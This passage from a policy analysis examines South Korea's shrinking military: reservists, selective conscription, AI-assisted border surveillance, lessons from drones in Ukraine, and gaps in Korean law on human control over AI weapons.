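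The lack of job security is another obstacle. Sergeants who want a long career need approval for long-term service, and by 2028 the army plans to approve everyone who applies. This should stop it from losing trained people who want to stay, although it gives commanders less chance to turn away weak sergeants. The army also wants to shorten the wait for promotion.

The reserves are also short of people. According to the ministry's reserve policy for 2026 to 2040, the military has assigned reservists to fewer than 70 percent of wartime posts at certain ranks, even after putting lower-ranked people in more senior posts. It has found people with suitable skills for fewer than half of the posts. The ministry now lets some former conscripts become reserve staff sergeants, and retired leaders can return to the reserves.

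Higher pay may attract more applicants, but a better test of the policy is how many sergeants stay after their first term. If most take the bonus and leave, the army will have to keep training replacements and will still lack the experienced people the 2040 plan depends on.

### Standing reservists and civilian staff

Ordinary reservists train for three or four days a year, while standing reservists volunteer for much more. Most standing reservists belong to a short-service group, whose service the ministry is raising from 15 days a year to 30. Those 30 days include two days every month, a few days with their wartime unit and one spare day. A smaller long-service group works for 70 to 180 days and helps to run reserve units.

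The enacted budget raises the number of standing reservists from 3,700 to 7,000. The reserve policy set a slower pace, with at least 6,000 by 2027, 16,000 in 2030, 30,000 in 2035 and 50,000 in 2040. The old legal limits allowed only 5,000 short-service and 700 long-service posts. The ministry planned to abolish both limits in 2026, and it cannot reach 7,000 without doing so.

In peacetime these reservists replace few full-time soldiers. If all 7,000 served 30 days, they would provide 210,000 days of work, about as much as 840 people working 250 days each. The long-service group raises the total somewhat. At 30 days each, 50,000 short-service reservists would equal about 6,000 full-time staff.

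The planned cut is therefore larger than the 2040 target for all defence personnel suggests. The total would fall from 560,000 to 500,000, a drop of 11 percent, but the drop is about 18 percent if each reservist is counted only for the days they work.

Reservists matter more in a war because South Korea's mobilisation divisions need large numbers of them to reach full strength. People who train 30 days a year should be much better prepared than those who train four days. Standing reservists would hold key posts, such as unit commanders and operators of major equipment. The ministry planned trials with two battalions in 2026 and one infantry battalion in each mobilisation division in 2027. It wants to reorganise all these divisions between 2029 and 2031.

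Finding 50,000 volunteers will be difficult. The whole reserve will shrink from 2.56 million people in 2025 to 1.37 million in 2040, because fewer men are leaving active service. About one reservist in 690 is a standing reservist today, and reaching 50,000 by 2040 would require one in 27.

Low pay, poor attendance and a lack of suitable leaders already limit the scheme, according to the reserve policy. In 2025 short-service reservists earned 100,000 won ($74) a day on weekdays and 150,000 won ($110) at weekends. The ministry plans to pay 150,000 won for every day in 2026 and 2027, or 4.5 million won ($3,300) for 30 days. It eventually wants pay to match a construction labourer's daily wage, which seems a sensible minimum for people giving up a weekend every month.

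Civilians are supposed to take over some non-combat work, with administration, supply and training the main candidates. The September proposal included money to put them in such posts, according to *“하사 월급 300만원” 군인 대우, 내년부터 달라진다* (김, 2026). The ministry is also discussing whether the coast guard, a separate agency, could take over watching the shoreline.

It is unclear how many more civilians the military would need. If the active force is 450,000, the military already has about 106,000 civilian and other staff, slightly more than it would need in 2040. If the active force is 480,000, it has about 76,000 and would need nearly a third more. Civilians have a clear advantage over conscripts because they can include women and older people, and a good mechanic can stay in the same workshop for 20 years.

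### Selective conscription

Selective conscription keeps the draft but lets men choose how to serve. In his Armed Forces Day speech of 1 October, Lee said they could serve a short term as ordinary soldiers or a longer one as "technology-intensive" sergeants, with preparation for later work or study. Edaily reported in June that the ministry would create the new posts in advanced technical fields.

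This was one of Lee's campaign promises. On 24 June he told marines on Yeonpyeong, an island near the sea border with North Korea, that he would keep the number of conscripts to a minimum, 뉴스토마토 reported. In August he linked the scheme directly to the "smart, elite force", according to Segye Ilbo.

The longer service term reduces the need for recruits. If 10,000 men a year chose to serve three years instead of 18 months, they would fill 30,000 posts instead of 15,000 once the scheme was fully running. Finding the 40,000 extra leaders in the 2040 plan would take about 13,300 such men a year, or roughly one in eight of those entering service.

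Longer terms also give the military more service from the same training. If a drone technician needs six months to learn the job, a three-year sergeant has 30 months left to do it, two and a half times the 12 months a conscript has.

Paying 40,000 more sergeants at the 2027 starting rate would cost 1.44 trillion won ($1.1 billion) a year, twice the enacted budget for AI and manned-unmanned systems. Housing and pensions would add to that, although the military would spend less on conscripts.

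The scheme may not attract enough men, because they can already volunteer as sergeants and too few do. It will help only if the new posts are clearly better than the existing ones. A recognised qualification or a job offer at the end could persuade more men to apply. But civilian employers want the same people. South Korean industry was short of about 40,000 technical workers at the end of 2024, according to a government survey cited by 송. Attractive technical posts could also draw applicants away from infantry units, which need sergeants too.

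If few men chose the longer option, the rest would still be drafted as ordinary soldiers, so the military wouldn't suddenly lose its recruits. But sergeants' posts would gradually go unfilled.

The scheme remains a proposal. The president's office said in August that the government would publish a detailed plan by the end of 2026, start the scheme in 2027 and adjust it after seeing early results (이, 2026, *대통령 띄운 ‘선택 모병제’… 靑 “연내 발표, 2027년 시행”*). By early December the government appeared not to have published the plan, introduced a bill or named units for a pilot. It also had not announced the length of service, the pay or the number of places. A small start in 2027 may still be possible, especially if the first recruits join under the existing rules for sergeants.

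Ahn described the scheme as part of a first stage of reform lasting until 2030. That is a more realistic period for judging it, because someone who joins for three years in 2027 will decide only in 2030 whether to stay.

### Longer service, women, volunteers and fewer exemptions

The government has other ways to find soldiers. The table shows estimates of how many people each would add in 2040 to the 170,000 conscripts available under today's rules. Keeping the force at 450,000 would take about 100,000 more people.

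| Change | Extra people in service in 2040 |
|---|---|
| 21 months of service instead of 18 | 28,000 |
| 24 months of service | 56,000 |
| Active service for 90% of men instead of 81% | 19,000 |
| Drafting women at the same rate and for the same term as men | about 160,000 |

Lengthening service is the simplest change, and it would keep trained conscripts in their units longer. But each man would lose more time from work or study, and the heaviest burden would fall on a generation that will also have to support many pensioners. It would also conflict with Lee's promise to rely less on conscripts. According to 임, the ministry lists "adjusting" the length of service among its reforms but does not specify whether it would become longer or shorter.

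Drafting women is the only change in the table that would close the gap by itself. The argument for it is partly about fairness, since only men are drafted now. Israel drafts both sexes, with 32 months of service for men and 24 for women, according to the reserve policy. Opponents can reply that equal service should not come before equal treatment in other parts of life. The Constitutional Court upheld the male-only draft in 2023, so the government is not legally required to change it.

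Conscripting women would also create practical problems. Under the reserve policy, mobilisation training sites were not due to get basic facilities for women until 2027, and those sites serve only a small number of women who used to be officers or sergeants. Housing more than 100,000 new female conscripts a year would take far more building. The military would also not need them all, so it would have to shorten everyone's service or conscript only some of the people eligible. Recruiting more women as sergeants seems a better fit for the 2040 plan, which already provides for enough conscripts.

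An all-volunteer force would end compulsory service and keep people for longer. The United States moved from conscription to volunteers after the Vietnam War, and Germany did so in 2011. If South Korean volunteers stayed for five years on average, a force of 350,000 would need 70,000 recruits a year, about a quarter of all the men and women who will turn 20 in 2040. Replacing the plan's 130,000 conscripts with volunteers on a new sergeant's pay would cost 4.7 trillion won ($3.4 billion) a year, before subtracting what the conscripts would have earned.

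When volunteers stay longer, fewer trained people also move into the reserves. The United States makes up for this partly with 764,000 selected reservists, most of whom train for 38 days a year. South Korea has no comparable force yet, with 7,000 standing reservists in the enacted budget. Ending the draft before building one would be a serious risk, because North Korea's army is much larger than South Korea's.

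Reducing exemptions would have the smallest effect, but it is the change closest to happening. Men with certain psychiatric conditions can currently do social service instead of active duty after six months of treatment or a month in hospital. The ministry's draft rules, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, would remove that option and exempt only men with at least a year of treatment.

The Center for Military Human Rights Korea, a campaign group, wants the ministry to withdraw the change. It argues that many men who now do social service would enter active units, and that the outcome could depend on who can afford a year of treatment. More than 200 soldiers a month already wait for psychiatric beds in four military hospitals, according to records the group obtained and 박 reported. Ham Seong-hyeon, who leads the group's defence monitoring team, said the new rules could burden commanders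 more than they help operations.

That objection is persuasive on military as well as humane grounds, because a conscript who needs constant supervision takes up the time of a sergeant, who is harder to replace. The ministry also wants to cut or abolish social service as a whole, which would send more men to the military but take workers away from the public institutions that use them.

Even together, 24 months of service and a 90 percent call-up rate would add about 82,000 people in 2040, short of the 100,000 needed to keep the force at its present size. They would also barely reduce the shortage of sergeants.

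## Whether machines can replace the missing soldiers

Machines could probably take over much of the work of watching South Korea's border, but they are much less likely to make up for 100,000 missing soldiers in a war. The largest troop saving the government has published is at the general outposts (GOP), where it wants to cut the number of guards from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040. That cut of 16,000 is about a sixth of the fall the ministry expects in the whole force by then.

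The case for replacing soldiers with machines has four premises:

1. Machines can do some of the jobs that soldiers do now.
2. They free more people than it takes to operate, repair and protect them.
3. They will be working before the soldiers are gone.
4. The smaller force could still fight a war with North Korea.

The argument holds only if all four conditions are met. Even a robot that works perfectly does not ease a shortage of soldiers in 2040 if it needs three mechanics or arrives in 2050.

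### Which jobs suit machines

Robots already do useful work in exercises. In one at Yangpyeong, east of Seoul, four-legged robots and bomb-disposal robots searched for mines ahead of a column of armoured vehicles, while drones watched from above (Dawn's *South Korea plans to deploy AI, drones to breach enemy minefields* (2026)). This spared soldiers from going first, though they still had to follow.

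Some jobs need almost no people once automated. Stars and Stripes (2026) describes a mosquito trap that American army medics are testing with South Korean researchers, after soldiers caught malaria in training. Its software identifies local species with more than 90 percent accuracy in about 90 seconds, a task that used to take up to two weeks. This task suits a machine because it has one right answer and a mistake does little harm.

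Software can watch a fence, a repetitive job that people do badly because almost nothing happens for months. But a guard also has to go out in the dark, find whoever touched the wire and work out whether he is a defector, a commando or a lost farmer. Soldiers will have to keep doing that work for the foreseeable future.

The military plans to free some soldiers from guard duty by replacing them with private guards rather than machines. In April 2026 Ahn Gyu-back, then defence minister, said it would give private companies more of the work of guarding rear bases, according to The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026).

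### How the GOP system works

The army first asked for a technological guard system in 2003 and began a trial with its 5th Division in July 2009, according to *차세대해안경계시스템에 관한 연구* (이, 신 and 차, 2022). It has been installing the system since 2013. *과학화경계시스템 UPS 축전지 교체주기 실증연구* (2024), a study of the system's backup batteries, lists four main parts: short- and medium-range cameras, fibre-optic sensors on the fence, control software that links the two, and an emergency power supply.

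When something presses or cuts the wire, the system and its guards should respond like this:

1. The sensor sends an alarm to a control room.
2. A soldier there checks the cameras covering that stretch of fence.
3. A team goes to the spot and looks for damage or tracks.
4. The control room reports to the battalion commander, who decides whether to start a search.

Only the first step is automatic, so the old system reduced the number of sentries along the wire but still needed people at every later step. AI image analysis is meant to help with the second step by picking out a human figure on the screen.

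The border is about 250 kilometres long, so a cut to 6,000 people would reduce the number of guards per kilometre from 88 to 24. Working in three shifts, that leaves eight on duty per kilometre, before subtracting anyone on leave or in training. If half of them watched screens, made repairs or commanded, the other half could form one six-person response team for every 1.5 kilometres. That seems workable for a single intruder, but it would be very thin on a stormy night with dozens of alarms, or if North Korea sent several groups at once.

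The ministry also intends to put drones and legged robots on the front line, connected by a network of AI sensors, according to *Corea del Sur impulsa la integración de sistemas de uso militar*. One South Korean robot, Raibo 2, can walk 43 to 67 kilometres on one charge, depending on the terrain. It could inspect a long stretch of fence and send back pictures, though a soldier would still have to make an arrest. In 2021 the arms-buying agency was already planning a six-month trial of a patrol robot with a camera, which ran along a rail at five metres per second, according to Janes (2021).

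### Three crossings that guards missed

Three people crossed the border between July 2020 and January 2022 without the military stopping them in time. The equipment recorded two of them repeatedly.

| Crossing | Equipment | People |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020, Ganghwa Island, going north | Recorded the man seven times; a backup recorder was faulty | Took him for floating debris |
| November 2020, eastern front, coming south | Fence sensors failed because of loose screws | Nobody had found the loose screws |
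| January 2022, eastern front, going north | Three cameras recorded him and an alarm sounded | Missed the pictures, found nothing at the fence and misread his direction |

The Ganghwa crossing was in a river mouth guarded by marines rather than at the GOP fence, but the cameras were similar. Twelve minutes after reaching a drainage channel, the man had squeezed through its old bars and was in the water. Ordinary cameras recorded him five times, and thermal cameras, which detect body heat, recorded him twice (Yang, in *Captured 7 Times on Military Surveillance Equipment During Defection to North Korea*). The military did not realise he had gone until eight days later, when it learned of the crossing from North Korean reports.

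The November crossing resulted mainly from an equipment failure. A former gymnast said he had jumped the fence, and investigators had him jump several times to check his story. The wire was pressed down, which should have triggered the sensors, according to BBC's *North Korea defectors*. The sensors failed because of poor maintenance, so people were also at fault, but no guard ignored an alarm.

In January 2022 sensors triggered an alarm as a man defected to North Korea, but the unit missed him. Six soldiers, including a platoon leader, responded, checked the fence for damage and reported nothing unusual. The unit then replayed the video but watched the wrong part, because the recorder's clock, which soldiers were supposed to synchronise twice a day, was about four minutes off. The head of the control room closed the matter without telling the battalion commander (Yang, in *This Man Was Able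 to Defect to North Korea*).

A thermal camera detected the man again at 9.17 that evening inside the demilitarised zone. The battalion commander assumed he was a defector coming south, but the man reached the North about an hour and a half later. Asia Economy reported that the ministry believed he was the man who had come south through the same division's sector in November 2020.

AI could have helped in at least two of these cases. Software that recognises people might have spotted the swimmer, though a head in dark water is hard to detect, and it should have had a better chance with a man climbing a fence. But in 2022 the alarm had already gone off, and a second one would not have corrected the clock or shown the commander which way the man was walking.

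A project due to finish in October 2028 is aimed more directly at those later mistakes. The software company MakinaRocks is developing a system that combines camera video, radio messages and written reports, then suggests to the commander how to respond. The budget is about 4.4 billion won ($3.2 million), according to Venture Square's *마키나락스, 국방 특화 AI 플랫폼 기반 지능형 GOP 작전지원체계 사업 수주*. GOP soldiers currently check by hand which troops and equipment are available. A system that automatically sent every unexplained alarm to the battalion commander would have been useful in 2022, even without AI.

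### Faults and false alarms

The GOP system had 2,749 faults and errors in the five years to August 2020, or 1.5 a day. Yang also reports in *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective* that every company that bid to supply it failed the tests, after which the military relaxed its performance requirements considerably. The ministry still promoted the system as able to defend the front with fewer troops.

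Heavy rain in August 2020 broke 15.9 kilometres of the sensor fence, about 6 percent of the line, and the army had not repaired it by early November (Yang, in *15.9km of Frontline Science-based Surveillance Network Not Restored*). Rain and fog also make the cameras less effective. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2023) therefore tested radar, which can detect objects in bad weather (*Efficacy analysis for the AI-based Scientific Border Security System based on Radar*). They argue that the system can reduce the number of troops needed only if it detects and identifies intruders reliably and produces far fewer false alarms.

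Reducing false alarms can greatly reduce the number of troops needed. Suppose deer, wind and falling branches set off 40 alarms a day in one sector, and six soldiers spend half an hour responding to each one. That takes 120 hours of work a day, or 15 soldiers on eight-hour shifts. If software correctly dismisses nine in ten of these alarms, the work falls to 12 hours a day, which two soldiers could cover.

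Real crossings are so rare that nearly all of the remaining alarms will also be false. A team that has checked the fence 500 times and found nothing is likely to do what the platoon leader's team did in 2022. Stricter filtering reduces that problem but increases the risk of dismissing a real intruder.

### What AI detection has changed

The first AI upgrade went to the 22nd Division, whose sector the man crossed in 2020 and 2022. The project began in 2022, and S-1, a Samsung-affiliated security company, finished installing new thermal cameras and image-analysis software in December 2024. The arms-buying agency says the cameras work well by day, at night and in bad weather and have reduced the problems caused by false alarms. Majumdar reports in *South Korea to install enhanced border surveillance systems* that the agency declined to give Janes more information.

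The main public evidence that AI has improved the fence is the buyer's own statement, which includes no detection rate or before-and-after count of false alarms. The Chinese newspaper Huanqiu Shibao, summarizing Korean press reports, says soldiers at the front complained that frequent false alarms led to more call-outs and repairs. They may have been using the older equipment, since most of the line had not received the upgrade.

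The proposed funding for a wider upgrade was 50 billion won ($37 million), or about 200 million won ($147,000) per kilometre, before parliament's defence committee cut GOP funding. If the upgrade freed 16,000 guards, that sum would be well below their combined annual pay, which would be 288 billion won ($212 million) at the 2025 rate for a top-rank conscript. But 50 billion won is only one year's instalment, and the software also depends on computers and networks that are funded separately.

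The military estimates that it needs about 50,000 graphics processors for its AI plans and has around 1 percent of them. It dropped a plan to buy 320 more for its weapons laboratory because it had nowhere suitable to put them. Security rules forbid it to use commercial cloud services, and protected underground data centres would cost more than 2 trillion won ($1.5 billion), according to Asia Economy's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them*. Monitoring the fence needs only a small part of this computing power, because software can analyse video close to the cameras. The shortage is more serious for the wider plan to link cameras, drones and robots.

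Sending the video is also difficult. Shin, Kim and Baik (2023) point out in *A Study on Establishing Scientific Guard Systems based on TVWS* that the army's tactical radio network has too little capacity to carry video well and does not reach everywhere. They suggest wireless links on unused television frequencies, which would be quicker to install and restore than cables. An enemy could try to jam those links, so the army would probably want to keep cables as well.

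### Do machines free more people than they need?

The government's case for replacing soldiers with machines is strongest at the border, where one camera operator can watch a stretch of fence that would otherwise need several sentries. But cameras also create work, because someone has to find, remove and replace any that aren't secure. In 2024 the ministry inspected its cameras over fears that they could leak information, and the military withdrew about 1,500, including some at general outposts (Asia Economy's *More CCTVs Withdrawn Due to Concerns Over Military Information Leaks* (2024)).

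Ahn said in April that he wanted about 50,000 technical personnel across the military who could operate advanced weapons, three times the number of guards he hoped to release from the GOP line. Many of the 50,000 would fill existing posts, so the figures do not show a net loss, but the military would be exchanging conscripts who need a few weeks' training for specialists who are harder to recruit.

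Adding machines can make a shortage of people worse, because some units already have more equipment than they can use. The army filled only 72.9 percent of its driver posts for the K9 howitzer in 2024, according to Huanqiu Shibao's summary. A former member of a mechanised infantry division said his unit had modern K-21 fighting vehicles but had to borrow people from other companies to take them on exercise, and sometimes skipped the infantry part of the training.

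Automating weapons the army already has is a more dependable way to reduce the number of soldiers it needs than adding drones. The newest K9 howitzer loads its own ammunition and needs a crew of three instead of five, so 100 howitzers would need 300 soldiers instead of 500. A later version, the K9A3, is meant to drive itself, according to Suon Choi (2026) in *South Korean Military-AI Integration*. A new drone frees soldiers only if the army cuts a post that the drone has made unnecessary.

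Enemy drones also create work. In October 2026 the US 7th Air Force, which is based in South Korea, asked companies for new ways to protect its sites against them (Harper, 2026, *7th Air Force seeks new counter-drone capabilities for point defense modernization*). South Korean bases need the same protection. If a base replaces ten gate guards with cameras but then needs ten people to watch for drones, it is safer but its staff is no smaller.

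### What earlier reforms delivered

South Korea already had a plan to replace soldiers with technology in 2018, when President Moon Jae-in's government launched Defence Reform 2.0 to cut the force from about 600,000 people to 500,000 by 2022. The Ministry of National Defense's research policy for 2019 to 2033 aimed for a "smart strong force" based on advanced science, almost the same phrase that Lee uses now. Moon's successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, followed with Defence Innovation 4.0, which set dates for AI in the ministry's *6대 국방운영중점 추진계획*.

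| Plan | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defence Reform 2.0 | 500,000 troops by 2022 | About 450,000 by July 2025 |
| Defence Innovation 4.0 | AI guarding at the GOP line and coast by 2023 | First division finished in December 2024; wider upgrade still to come |
| Defence Innovation 4.0 | Crewless combat vehicles and boats by 2027 | First Arion-SMET ground vehicles due in 2027–2028 |
| Defence Innovation 4.0 | AI support for command decisions from 2028 | AI functions in the allied command system due by 2029 |

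The troop cuts came first and went further than planned. According to Militarnyi's *South Korea's Army Shrunk by More Than 100,000 Troops in Six Years*, the force fell from 563,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025. The army has disbanded or merged 17 of the 59 divisions and other large units it had in 2006. At the end of 2023, the defense ministry still intended to keep 500,000 troops, but parliament's budget office expected that to become difficult from 2025 (Yang, *Maintaining 500,000 Troops Will Be Difficult from Next Year*).

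South Korea has fewer soldiers both because births fell and because Moon's reform shortened army service from 21 months to 18. For the same yearly intake, the shorter term reduces the number of conscripts in uniform by about 14 percent. The government chose to shorten service before it had machines to take over the conscripts' work.

The technology was late, but not hopelessly late. AI guarding reached its first division about a year after the whole line was supposed to have it. The ground vehicle may arrive roughly on schedule, but in small numbers. The ministry's original third stage, full autonomy in command systems from 2028, now looks unrealistic.

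More money has not closed the gap in defence technology with the United States. The Ministry of National Defense's *2023-2037 국방과학기술혁신 기본계획* (2023) put South Korea at 79 percent of the American level in 2021, up from 78 percent in 2008. Spending on defence research rose by half between 2019 and 2022. The Americans were improving too, so a steady percentage still means real progress, but it gives little reason to expect a sudden leap.

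Lee's plan has two advantages over the earlier ones. Image recognition is much better than it was in 2018, and the deadline for the GOP cut is 14 years away. After newspapers questioned the cut, Ahn wrote on Facebook that the ministry would make the cut in phases and that there was "no need to fear that troop numbers will be reduced tomorrow" (TASS's *South Korea to pivot to AI border surveillance amid baby shortage*). The number of conscripts will also stay fairly steady until 2035.

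This leaves about eight years to install and test the equipment before the steepest fall. But the machines are already late for the posts that are empty now. Jin Hwal-min, a political scientist at Chonnam National University, told the South China Morning Post that the most pressing problem was a severe shortage of troops to patrol the demilitarised zone.

### What drones have done to infantry in Ukraine

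Ukraine offers the best evidence on whether drones reduce the need for soldiers, because both sides use them in large numbers. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. They also found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. At a 70 percent failure rate, people have to arm, launch and steer ten drones to get three hits.

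Drones have helped Ukraine hold its front with fewer infantry. Attackers crossing open ground are likely to be seen and hit kilometres before they reach a trench, so the defenders can keep fewer people in it. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots.

Yet Ukraine has remained desperately short of infantry while its drone force has grown. It lowered the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25 in April 2024. In 2025 small groups of Russian soldiers repeatedly slipped between thinly held Ukrainian positions, especially in woods, towns and bad weather. Drones could kill some of them, but soldiers still had to clear cellars. Ukraine also set up a separate branch for crewless systems, which needs pilots, mechanics, engineers and jamming specialists from the same limited population as the infantry.

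Drones may reduce the number of soldiers an army needs despite Ukraine's shortage, since Ukraine has suffered heavy losses and might have needed far more infantry without drones. They probably let an army stop an attack with fewer people at the front, while many of the others move to new jobs behind it. That should help South Korea defend a fixed border, but it gives much less support for shrinking the whole force by the number of soldiers that drones seem to replace.

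The two fronts are also very different. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in January 2025 that Ukraine had 880,000 troops facing about 600,000 Russians on its territory. Ukraine's front was more than 1,000 kilometres long, so it had fewer than 880 people per kilometre, counting everyone in uniform. A South Korean force of 350,000 would have 1,400 per kilometre. But North Korea has about 1.2 million troops, more than three times as many, whereas Ukraine's troops outnumbered the Russians on its territory.

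### Could 350,000 people fight North Korea?

The state-funded Korea Institute for Defense Analyses has concluded that South Korea needs at least 500,000 troops to repel an invasion, according to Vietnam Star. Vietnam Star also cites a rule of thumb that a defender needs at least a third of the attacker's strength. Against an enemy of 1.2 million, that means at least 400,000 troops, 50,000 more than the South would have in 2040.

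Such ratios are a poor guide by themselves. The rule applies best to a single battle, and it counts a hungry conscript with an old rifle the same as a pilot in a KF-21. The South would also have its reserves and American support. But the total of 350,000 includes the navy and air force, and a surprise attack might not leave enough time to mobilise reservists.

The need to hold ground is the strongest argument for keeping a large number of soldiers. A drone can destroy a tank, but it cannot search houses, guard prisoners or feed a town. If a war or the collapse of the regime took South Korean troops into the North, they would have to do these jobs among about 26 million people. The American researchers Bruce Bennett and Jennifer Lind estimated in 2011 that stabilising the North would take 260,000 to 400,000 troops even under fairly favourable conditions. The estimate is old, but no robot in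 the current plans would reduce it much. The entire 2040 force would fall within that range, leaving almost nobody for other tasks.

Asia Economy's *US Army to Cut 24,000 Troops in 5 Years* argues that Korea's terrain would leave the army badly short of people even with AI and crewless weapons. Mountain ridges block radio signals, and trees hide infantry from cameras. The mountains also force tanks and lorries onto a few roads, which helps a defender with drones. Terrain is therefore a better argument against using machines to advance north than against using them to stop an invasion.

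A smaller force that relies on machines can also fail all at once. Choi warns that a strike on a single network hub could paralyse the whole command system, and that jamming could disable weapons that depend on communications. A division of 10,000 people loses strength gradually as it takes casualties, but a division of 6,000 that depends on one data network might lose most of its advantage in an hour unless it had practised fighting without the network.

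Supporters of the plan can accept much of this and still reply, with good reason, that South Korea will have too few young men to staff its military as it does now. Ahn said it was "physically impossible" to "maintain the old system" of lines of troops along the fence. Jang Won-joon, a defence technology specialist at Jeonbuk National University, told Stars and Stripes that the falling number of young people would inevitably put pressure on a force built around manpower. No policy can now add to the number of men who will turn 20 in 2040. The alternatives to the plan are therefore a force of 350,000 people without the machines, or one that drafts women or keeps men in service for longer.

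The planned force would clearly be stronger than one of the same size with less technology. Brigadier General Kurt Helphinstine, deputy commander of the US 7th Air Force, calls large numbers of cheap autonomous systems a "significant force multiplier" that would strengthen deterrence. Jang also expects better surveillance and precision strikes to make the South a stronger ally. These are sound reasons to buy machines, but they do not show how many soldiers the military can safely do without. Ahn himself told a seminar in June that "technology alone is not enough" (Herald Business' *War paradigm shifting fast*).

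The ministry could partly answer this question with a trial at the fence before it cuts any more posts. The 22nd Division has had AI cameras since December 2024, which covers a full year of snow, fog and summer storms. Soldiers playing intruders could try to cross at random times, first with the present number of guards and then with a quarter of them. The ministry could then compare how many intruders the guards caught, how long it took and how many false alarms they answered.

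## Human control over AI weapons

South Korea appears to have no law that specifically requires a person to approve an AI weapon's targets. The AI Basic Act, the country's main law on AI, excludes purely military systems, and by early December 2026 parliament had apparently not passed a separate defence AI bill. The laws of war still prohibit commanders from using a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, but they do not specify how much of the targeting decision a machine may make.

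### Three questions to ask about an attack

Countries have no agreed definition of "human control", but three questions cover most of what they argue about:

- Who selects the target?
- Who can stop the attack?
- Who answers for a mistake?

At United Nations talks in 2025, Pakistan proposed distinguishing human judgement from human control. As Hankyoreh 21 explains it, human judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive. Human control is the power to act on that judgement by starting, changing or halting the attack, or by limiting where and for how long the weapon operates.

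Most of the machines in the 2027 budget raise few problems of human control, because a soldier steers them or has to approve each shot. The medium-sized attack drone raises more, because it can recognise and strike targets by itself. According to BizHanKook, it also has a link to low-orbit satellites. An operator could in principle use that link to watch the drone and call off an attack, but an enemy will try to jam the link.

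### When the drone loses its link

Suppose an officer sends the drone to destroy a mobile air-defence radar. She sets a search area, a type of target and a limit of one hour. After 30 minutes the link fails. What the drone does next depends on a setting that someone chose before launch:

| Setting | Who selects the target | Who can stop the attack | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up and return or crash safely | Nobody | No attack takes place | A jammer is enough to defeat the drone |
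| Attack only a target that the officer has already approved | The officer | Nobody | The scene may have changed |
| Keep searching and attack anything that matches | The software, within the officer's limits | Nobody | The software may choose wrongly |

The safety of the second setting depends on how recently the officer gave her approval. At 180 kilometres per hour, the drone covers 30 kilometres in ten minutes. In that time, a bus full of civilians could stop beside the radar, and the officer could not withdraw her approval.

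With the third setting, even accurate software can make many mistakes if there are far more civilian vehicles than military ones. For example, if software that classifies 98 percent of vehicles correctly searches an area with 5 radar trucks and 500 civilian lorries, it would mark about 5 trucks and 10 lorries as targets, so two thirds of its targets would be civilian. In a smaller area with the same 5 trucks but only 20 lorries, about 8 percent would be civilian. The officer's choice of area can therefore matter more than a small improvement in the software.

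The developers do not appear to have said publicly which setting the South Korean drone uses.

Kim Myung-joo, head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, proposed three safeguards at a defence seminar in September, ZDNet Korea reported. He wants a kill switch that works from outside the weapon, a record of what the AI detected and decided, and safety checks by someone other than the developer or the user. He also warned that a commander short of time may simply accept what the screen shows, so a right of final approval is worth little unless the commander can really refuse.

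These proposals are sensible, but the first two are hard to apply to this drone. An external kill switch needs the radio link that the enemy is jamming, and a drone that blows itself up destroys any record it has not already transmitted. An onboard timer would be more dependable. It could disarm the warhead unless the drone had received a fresh approval in, say, the past five minutes, though the enemy could still save some targets by jamming.

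The third question is the hardest. The officer chose the area, a programmer trained the software, a tester passed it and a general approved its use. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so if all four acted carefully and the drone still hit a bus, a court might convict nobody. The state could compensate the victims, but that would not establish who should have acted differently. One remedy is to make a named officer responsible for the limits on each mission and a second officer responsible for certifying each version of the software.

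According to Financial News, the defence ministry is also working on a rule that would give soldiers a legal basis for refusing unlawful orders. The rule is a response to the illegal declaration of martial law in December 2024 and is unrelated to AI. But such a right protects civilians only when a soldier has a decision to make, which is not the case when a drone searches on its own.

### South Korean law in December 2026

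The AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Article 4 excludes AI developed and used only for defence or national security, and leaves it to a presidential decree to specify which systems qualify. Excluded systems are exempt from the act's later articles, which cover safety duties, impact assessments and the responsibilities of companies that supply "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). The act includes a term for Kim's kill switch, the "emergency stop function", but the act does not apply to a purely military drone.

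The word "only" limits the exclusion. If a company sells the same language model to hospitals and the army, the act should still cover at least the civilian version. The exclusion therefore applies most fully to weapons, which have no civilian version.

Parliament has shown little interest in extending the AI Basic Act to the military. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine proposed amendments between 22 June and 3 August, and none of those described would do so. One would let the government designate and manage AI models that seriously threaten national security, a separate issue from the military's own weapons. An amendment that passed in October deals with training data.

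On 27 January, 33 lawmakers from the two largest parties proposed a separate law. They argued that no existing law systematically regulates how the military develops, operates and ensures the safety of AI, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026). The bill would create a policy centre, a research institute and a committee to decide defence AI policy, and would require the government to write a basic plan every three years.

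Boo Seung-chan of the Democratic Party, one of the bill's sponsors, called it "a foundational framework rather than focusing on regulation", with a minimum of principles and accountability, in IANS's *South Korea* (2026). His co-sponsor was Yoo Yong-won, the opposition member who has criticised the government for moving too slowly on unmanned systems. Neither the sponsors' statements nor the press summaries mention a rule on who selects targets or who can stop an attack, so the bill could pass and still leave both questions to the ministry.

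On 7 October the ministry told parliament's defence committee that it wanted the bill to become law by the end of the year, to make military AI safe and reliable. The committee had passed 19 bills in April, including one to support defence chips, but the ministry did not name the AI bill among them. In November Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the national AI strategy committee, said ministries should follow a common direction centred on the AI Basic Act in new laws, the Electronic Times reported. If that applies to defence, the bill could borrow some of the act's civilian duties, such as human supervision.

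South Korea's Defense Ministry has created a bureau and a senior post to oversee military AI from purchase to use. The ministry appears to have no public rule like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In a November 2025 summary of its AI plans, the ministry promises to deploy AI weapons continuously and mentions no limits on what they may attack. It may have stricter internal rules, but outsiders cannot check them.

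### Testing before use

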